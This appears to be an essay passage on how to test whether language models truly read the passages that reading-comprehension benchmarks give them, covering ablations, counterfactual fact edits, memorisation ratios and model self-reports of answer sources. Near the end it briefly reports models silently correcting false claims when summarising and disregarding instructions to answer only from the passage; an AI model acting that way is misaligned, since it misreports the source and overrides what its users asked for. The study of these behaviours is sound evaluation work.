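BERT is long out of date, and a stronger model might be expected to rely more on meaning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated several ablations with eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Their main tests use sentence pairs of the same kind as SNLI's. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

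R = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (original score − chance).

With every noun deleted, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their performance on MNLI, an older benchmark, and 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. Model size made little difference. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about the same share on both (43% and 38%), but it answered only 400 items per task.

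A further test of eight language models used 368 new items, built from recent Wikipedia text to rule out memorisation. Two other models wrote the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some without its known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the items without clues. With the text intact, they scored 93% to 98% on the items without clues, so they could draw the inferences when no familiar shortcut was available. A shortcut in a benchmark makes its score ambiguous, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

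A low score after an ablation can also understate what a model can still do if the model has a fixed preference for one answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept 22% of its performance as measured by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this bias. Refusals can similarly hide a model's ability in the no-context control.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested models on biomedical yes-or-no questions with passages of evidence. Without the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because their training had covered the subject. Jumbling such passages reveals little about reading, since the models mostly didn't need them to answer.

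Newer models can also use shuffled text in a related task. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) had models extract answers from written reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The models scored 62% to 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but below 3% when random words replaced them. Written reasoning often states its answer, so the models may have been finding the answer more than understanding the reasoning. Still, the result suggests that word order matters less to these models than one might expect.

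In shuffling tests, a stronger model may work out the original order and then read normally, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the question is solvable without grammar. Sugawara's annotators could hardly ever reconstruct shuffled text, but a 2026 model might. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) suggests a way to check this, by asking models to restore scrambled text and counting only exact reconstructions.

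For long documents, the corresponding question is how much of the text a model needs at once. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) let models search a document and read parts of it, and regularly condensed what they had read. The tests included LongBench v2, and the main models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Accuracy fell little or not at all when the models kept only a short stretch of text in view. A high score on a long document is therefore weak evidence that a model can take in the whole document at once. The result doesn't prove that the questions depend on one short section, because a model could have worked through the whole document in pieces.

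*LongBench Pro* (2026) labels its tasks by whether they need the full text or only one segment. Such labels are useful, but people should check them. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) compared the sentences that models and experts chose as evidence for an answer, and found that the models tended to choose fewer, often only one. A model labelling a benchmark could therefore class questions as simpler than they are.

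### Finding the answer is part of reading

A defender of SQuAD can reply that people read to find things. Looking up a departure time in a timetable is reading, even though it doesn't require inference. Sugawara and colleagues partly agree. They say that not every question has to require every skill, and that a question may require difficult reasoning to identify a sentence, even if the grammar of that sentence hardly matters.

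The reply is sound, but it supports only a narrower claim. If a model scores 90% on SQuAD and near zero in fair controls, it is getting its answers from the passage, and it can find stated facts in a short encyclopaedia passage when the questions are worded much like the text. This ability is useful, but the results don't show that the model could handle different wording or questions about what the text implies.

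*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* uses a theory from psychology to describe what else reading comprehension involves. Readers first decode words and grammar (the surface structure), then connect statements (the textbase), and finally build a coherent picture of the events (the situation model). Its example is a story about a princess who climbs out of a tower and ends up in a forest while her mother is asleep.

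- "Who climbed out of the castle?" needs only the surface structure.
- "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is meant to test the textbase, because a reader has to connect "she" with the princess and the climb with an escape. But a model could also answer by looking for a place name.
- "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" needs the situation model. The story doesn't say that the princess would be caught.

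If a model fell to chance on all three questions without the story, the control would not reveal these differences. A benchmark made up of the first kind of question can't support a claim that the model comprehends stories, because that claim has to cover the third kind as well.

### What else a claim about comprehension needs

In validity theory, construct irrelevance means that something other than the intended ability affects the score, and construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of that ability (Freiesleben and Zezulka). A near-chance score on a fair control is evidence against one source of construct irrelevance, the use of knowledge and clues available without the passage, but it is not evidence for or against construct underrepresentation.

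They recommend four steps: define the claim, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, look for evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence. For example, to claim that a model comprehends short stories, the test stories must be new to the model and representative of short stories, and the result must hold on other sets of stories and in other answer formats. The questions must also cover what comprehending a story involves, which requires a theory such as the three levels above.

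A narrower claim can be justified when a broader one is not. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. When researchers collected a new version by the same method, models scored 11% to 14% lower but kept the same ranking. Likewise, the claim that one model handles a certain kind of reading question better than another needs less support than the claim that either comprehends what it reads.

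Question design can supply some of the missing evidence. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* suggests questions that depend on each other. For example, a model that can answer where the princess went after escaping should also be able to answer who escaped and from where. A benchmark could give credit only when all three answers are right, so that a lucky match with a place name would help less. Other evidence comes from comparisons with other tests. Scores on the benchmark should correlate more strongly with scores on other reading tests than with scores on general knowledge tests.

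Many benchmark papers offer little evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues found some in just over half of the papers they reviewed, but they counted generously, accepting even an argument that the design better captured what users want. Only 35.2% of the papers compared the new benchmark with others for a similar ability, 32.4% with human performance and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. To compare results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review covers language-model benchmarks of all kinds, so the figures for reading tests may differ. Its judgments are also partly subjective, as reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

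Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any other ability that a task requires, as the no-context control does for general knowledge. They also recommend studying the wrong answers, which takes little extra work once the results are in. If a model reads the card in the bakery window and answers that Ines closed early, it has probably missed the joke, which is a failure of comprehension. But if it loses the mark for writing "flatbread" when the required answer was the letter B, the mistake has nothing to do with reading.

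## Changing facts in the passage to see whether the answer changes

A model that can answer a question without the passage may still use the passage when it has one. In the invented test, the model could answer 140 questions with or without the passage, and the controls can't show whether it used the passage for those. To find out whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, a researcher has to change the passage so that the two lead to different answers.

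### Swapping the whole passage

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, asked whether models trained on full inputs rely on the clues that question-only models reveal. They replaced one part of each input with the corresponding part of a random example and measured how often the prediction changed. They averaged this share over five replacements and called it "attentiveness".

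For a reading benchmark, this test is the irrelevant-context condition scored differently. The correct response to a swapped passage is "no answer", so the dataset must allow that response. The test counts only questions for which the model gave some other answer before the swap.

When given an unrelated passage, the 12 models trained on SQuAD 2.0 changed 97.6% to 99.5% of their predictions. On MNLI, a sentence-pair benchmark, models given an unrelated premise changed only 46.9% to 81.8%. Both datasets contain clues that help models answer from partial inputs. Across three reading datasets, question-only models beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet models trained on full inputs still changed more than 95% of their predictions when the passage was swapped. The question-only scores look suspiciously high (98.5% on SQuAD 2.0), so this contrast may be less sharp. Still, the MNLI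 models evidently relied on the clues much more than the reading models did.

When GPT-3's prompt included more worked MNLI examples, its accuracy tended to rise, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three sets.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that only matches words would do very well on this test, because a random passage shares few words with the question. The test shows that a model detects when the text doesn't fit the question, but not that it takes its answer from the text when the text does fit.

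### Altering one fact

A more informative design keeps the passage and changes only the fact that determines the answer. Take the sentence about eggs in the bakery passage:

> Water boils at a lower temperature at that height, so her boiled eggs need a few extra minutes and the guests complain.

The altered version reads:

> Water boils at a higher temperature at that height, so her boiled eggs are ready a few minutes early and the guests complain.

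The question is the same for both: "According to the passage, how does the cooking time for eggs in Orla compare with the time at sea level?" With the original sentence, "longer" is correct whether the model read it or remembered the physics. With the altered sentence, the possible answers point to different sources:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Shorter | The model followed the text |
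| Longer | The model kept to what it remembered, or misread the text |
| The same, no answer, or a remark that the passage is wrong | Needs a closer look |

The edit has to change both halves of the sentence. If it changed only "lower" to "higher", the passage would still mention the extra minutes, and a careful reader could defend either answer.

The researcher should first ask the question several times without the passage, because "longer" counts as a remembered answer only if the model reliably gives it from memory. The researcher should also test the model with the original passage. If the model fails there too, the edit didn't cause the failure.

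When a story is made up for the test, the model has no remembered fact for the passage to contradict. *Encode Once, Answer Many* uses a version of the design that still works for such stories, asking the same question about two copies of a passage that differ in one invented name, number or date. In the bakery story, one copy could say that Ines baked flatbread and the other that she made pancakes, and the options would include both. A model that picks flatbread for one copy and pancakes for the other must be getting the answer from the passage. The paper applies this comparison to a method that stores each passage in a small add-on to the model's weights, but the comparison works just as well with passages in a prompt.

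The program that counts shared words would also switch from flatbread to pancakes. So a switch, like the context gain, shows that the passage determined the answer, but not that the model understood the passage. A researcher can make the test harder by changing a sentence that implies the answer without stating it.

Many studies summarise the results as a memorisation ratio, which *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines as

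MR = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers),

where the substitute is the answer in the altered text. The ratio leaves out every other response. Suppose one model follows the altered text on 60 of 100 questions, keeps the original answer on 20 and says something else on 20. Another follows the text on 15, keeps the original on 5 and says something else on 80. Both have a ratio of 0.25, although the second model hardly ever gave the answer in the text. Reporting all three counts avoids this.

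### Replacing every name and number

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole documents in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions for each. For each document they made ten fictitious variants by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers with invented ones. In one variant, a country called Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938 and forms a "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11.

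Rules written for each document keep its altered versions consistent. If nine injured and five dead make up fourteen casualties in the original, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in the same order, and lifespans stay realistic. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the rules, questions and answers, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction.

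The 12 questions combine four types (finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inference) with three kinds of answer: those that change with the facts, those that stay the same, and those the document doesn't contain, in which case the model should say so. Each fictitious question has a factual counterpart with the same structure, so a difference in scores can't come from a difference in subject matter, as Tighidet and colleagues found it could in an earlier benchmark.

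They tested nine models. The middle columns show accuracy on all question types. The fourth shows accuracy on only the reasoning questions whose answers change, and the last shows how often wrong answers to those questions repeated the real-world fact.

| Model | Factual | Fictitious | Change on reasoning questions (points) | Real fact repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | −7.8 | 2.0% |
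| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | −8.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | −6.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | −7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | −6.5 | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | −6.5 | 1.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | −8.1 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | −6.6 | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | −7.8 | 2.5% |

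All nine drops on the reasoning questions are statistically significant, based on confidence intervals that account for questions sharing a document. The drops are similar in size, although the models differ widely in accuracy. Overall scores fell less because two thirds of the questions have answers that don't depend on the replaced facts. Even so, Sonnet's overall error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

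On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three of the nine models did significantly worse. The replacements also helped on some questions. Sonnet got the factual question wrong in 2.1% of the cases where it answered the fictitious variant correctly, and it got the fictitious variant wrong in 5.5% of the cases where it answered the factual question correctly.

### A familiarity effect or simple recall

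The drop shows that models do better with a document about things they know. One explanation is that they skip the reading and recall the answer. If they did this with the fictitious documents too, their wrong answers should often be the real-world facts. For example, a model asked about the invented space programme would give a figure from Apollo. Another explanation is that familiar names and numbers make a document easier to work with, so unfamiliar ones cause more mistakes of every kind.

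The low rates in the last column, from 1.0% to 3.2%, favour the second explanation, but they understate how often the wrong answers gave the real fact. They appear to be averages over all the questions, with a question counted as zero if the model never got it wrong. The paper describes this method for a follow-up test, and the main figures are consistent with it. For Sonnet, a rate of 2.0% across 300 questions with ten variants each could mean that up to 60 of its 325 wrong answers, or 18%, gave the real fact. The maximum share is lower for the other models, so most of the errors were still something other than the real fact.

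The name Velanthor gives a model no cue to the country it replaced, so the model may never recall facts about that country. Tighidet and colleagues also ran a version that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, so that a model that answered from memory would give the old number. In the four models they tested, the rate was still only about 2% to 3%, averaged in the same way.

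This is good evidence against recall as the main cause of the wrong answers, but weaker evidence about the right answers to the factual questions. A model might read the document and use memory only where the text is hard to understand. Memory would not help with the fictitious document, so the model would make an ordinary reading mistake there, which would look the same as a familiarity effect.

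Other results also suggest that the cause isn't simple. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data researchers can search, documents with more common names didn't show larger drops (the correlation was −0.10, not significantly different from zero). More reasoning didn't close the gap for GPT-OSS-20B either. The gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

Scores tended to be slightly lower when only some of the facts were replaced than when all of them were. Sonnet scored 91.9% with 80% of the entities replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. A partly changed document contradicts what the model knows about the names that remain, which a fully fictitious document does not. The difference is small, though, and may be due to chance.

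### Passages that people have edited over time

Wikipedia editors keep rewriting the articles from which many benchmarks took their passages, which creates a natural version of this experiment. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) collected later versions of passages from six benchmarks and kept those that still contained the answer. Since only the wording changes, a reader who relies on the text should be unaffected.

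The researchers tested eight small open models with public training data. They measured how similar each edited passage was in meaning to the training-data article with the same title, and excluded questions the model could answer without the passage. Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMo-2-7B scored 71.1% on the passages most similar to its training data and 12.5% on the least similar.

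A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of how the questions were selected. Removing the questions that the model answered correctly without the passage leaves only those it got wrong, so a model that ignored the passage would score close to zero. If so, OLMo-2-7B mostly kept its first answer when the passage was unfamiliar. The figure may be unreliable, since 12.5% could come from as few as eight questions.

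Heavily edited passages could also be harder. To check this, the researchers tested people on a sample with equal numbers from each level of similarity, and human accuracy showed no consistent decline. This makes the study much more convincing, because it shows that the passages were still answerable. But similarity wasn't assigned at random, so heavily edited subjects could differ in other ways that affect models more than people. The models' decline was also much less steep on HotpotQA than on SQuAD 2.0 and BoolQ. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and stronger ones may cope better.

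### Asking the model where its answer came from

Asking a model whether it used the passage would take much less work than changing the passage's facts. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models answer that question. The models read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, such as the capital of France, and then had to name the source of their answer as "context" or "knowledge". When the document stated that the capital is Paris, they answered "Paris" and reported "context". When it was a sentence about snow, they also answered "Paris" but reported "knowledge".

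Models could report the source of their answers by looking back at the document and checking whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the document's part of the cache, the stored results of processing the earlier text, after the models had answered but before asking them about the source. The reports never changed, even though the models could quote the new document.

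They then copied the part of the cache belonging to the question and answer from one run to another that had the same question and answer ("Paris") but had started from a different document. In every case, the report then matched the run that supplied the copied part. The reports therefore depend on something the model stored while it was answering, and are not a fresh judgment about the document.

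This makes a model's report more interesting than a guess after the fact, but it doesn't make the report accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were the expected ones, so the perfect rates don't measure how often models report their source correctly. The model may also store the fact that the document contained the answer, rather than the fact that it used the document to answer. These can differ when the model already knows the answer, which is the case that matters here. If a model knows that Paris is the capital of France and the document also states it, "context" is the expected report, but the experiment doesn't test whether the answer came from the document.

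A model's report therefore can't replace an altered-fact test, but a researcher could use the test to check the report. They could take the questions where the model reports "context" with the original passage, alter the relevant fact, and measure how often the answer changes to match. The reports would be useful only if they predicted these changes much better than the model's average rate of following the text does.

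### Edits that make the passage worse

Altered-fact tests rely on the new passage being as clear as the old one, which it often wasn't in early studies. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives an example in which an automatic substitution made "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) deliberately replaced some answers with ones of the wrong type. When a name or other text replaced a number, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. A high memorisation ratio on such items doesn't indicate poor reading, because keeping the original answer is sensible when the alternative is nonsense.

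Substitutes of the right type can also cause problems. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) uses passages that assert one false fact about a real entity while the rest of the text still fits the true fact, and notes that this makes them internally inconsistent. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still mentions the Seine, a reader who notices the Seine has a reason to doubt that the tower is in Rome.

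Two approaches reduce the problem, but each has a drawback. *COFFEQA* (2026) instructs a model to replace only the answer and any words that depend on it grammatically. This keeps the two versions very similar, but other clues to the original answer may survive. *MemoReason* replaces nearly everything, and its annotators also toned down descriptions that would identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter". That removes most contradictions, but a reader then has to keep track of dozens of strange names, which may make the passage harder for people as well as models.

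Two checks can show how much of a drop comes from the editing itself:

- Have people answer questions on both versions, as Wu and colleagues did with their edited passages. If people also do worse on the altered version, the text has become harder.
- Make an edit of the same size that doesn't affect the answer. In the bakery passage, the village could be called Tarn instead of Orla. If accuracy on the flatbread question falls after that edit, some of the effect of altering the key fact is probably disruption too.

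### Reading the text and obeying it

A false passage tests both whether the model read the text and whether it will repeat what the text claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which deals with summaries of documents containing false claims, separately labels several ways a model can depart from the text. The model may silently correct the claim, so that a study "confirming" that 2 + 2 = 5 becomes one confirming that it is 4. It may also present the document as satire or a thought experiment, refuse the task, or report the claim faithfully but add a note that it is wrong. A model that adds such a note has clearly read the claim, and one that silently corrects it may have read it too.

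Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, separated reading from obedience by using invented facts. They wrote three versions of 50 very simple items:

| Version | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Contradicting | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
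| Imaginary | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | What did the Zogloxians fight for? |

All the models scored close to 100 F1 on the supported and imaginary versions. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 fell below 70, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts, but GPT-4 was practically unaffected with the other. A model that can find what the imaginary Zogloxians fought for can also find what a sentence claims about Wollstonecraft, so the drop is little evidence of poor reading ability. The models weren't mostly repeating what they remembered either, since 93% of the errors examined on the contradicting version were replies that the text didn't answer the question, and only 7% were the real-world fact.

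Using imaginary facts also reduces interference from memory when testing understanding. Basmov and colleagues changed the text to "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" and asked the same question. The text no longer establishes what they fought for, so the model should decline to answer. All the models did much worse on hypothetical statements, usually because they answered as if the "might" were absent. A program that only matches words would make the same mistake. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better, but the test is easy to repeat.

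Most models scored higher on hypothetical statements when the text contradicted what they had learned in training. They tended to decline to answer whenever there was such a conflict, and for these statements declining was correct. A conflict with learned facts can therefore make a model's reading look better or worse than it is, depending on which response the test counts as correct.

The instruction also affects the answer, though models don't always follow it. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), GPT-5.2 was told to choose among four answers using only the passage, but it often failed to pick the passage's answer when that answer was implausible and contradicted its knowledge. It scored about 31 points lower in those cases than when the passage agreed with its knowledge. In another task, it was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, but it still took false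 answers from the passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Failure to read the passage can't alone explain either result. When the task was only to copy out the sentence containing the answer, contradictions had little effect.

A researcher who wants to measure reading can therefore make it as clear as possible that the question is about the text. The words "according to the passage" help, and a stronger instruction may help too. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tests one that tells the model to treat its input as authoritative even if it seems false, and not to correct it. The wording has to be the same in every condition, as in the controls. Invented facts are even better when the researcher can use them, because they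 don't conflict with what the model has learned.

Contradictory passages are the right choice for testing which source a model will rely on in use, and the test should give the same instruction as the deployed system. A model that rejects a false medical claim may be doing what its users want, even though it scores zero for following the text.

The same conflict can affect the marking. Sun, Bai and Dredze describe a passage that says most toothaches are easy to treat at home and then recommends sandpaper and motor oil. Asked whether home treatment is possible, a model answered "yes", which was correct according to the passage, and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, agreement between the judge and human markers was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 among the humans.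 When facts have been altered, it is safer to use fixed options or compare answers with a list of accepted wordings, and to have a person check the rest.
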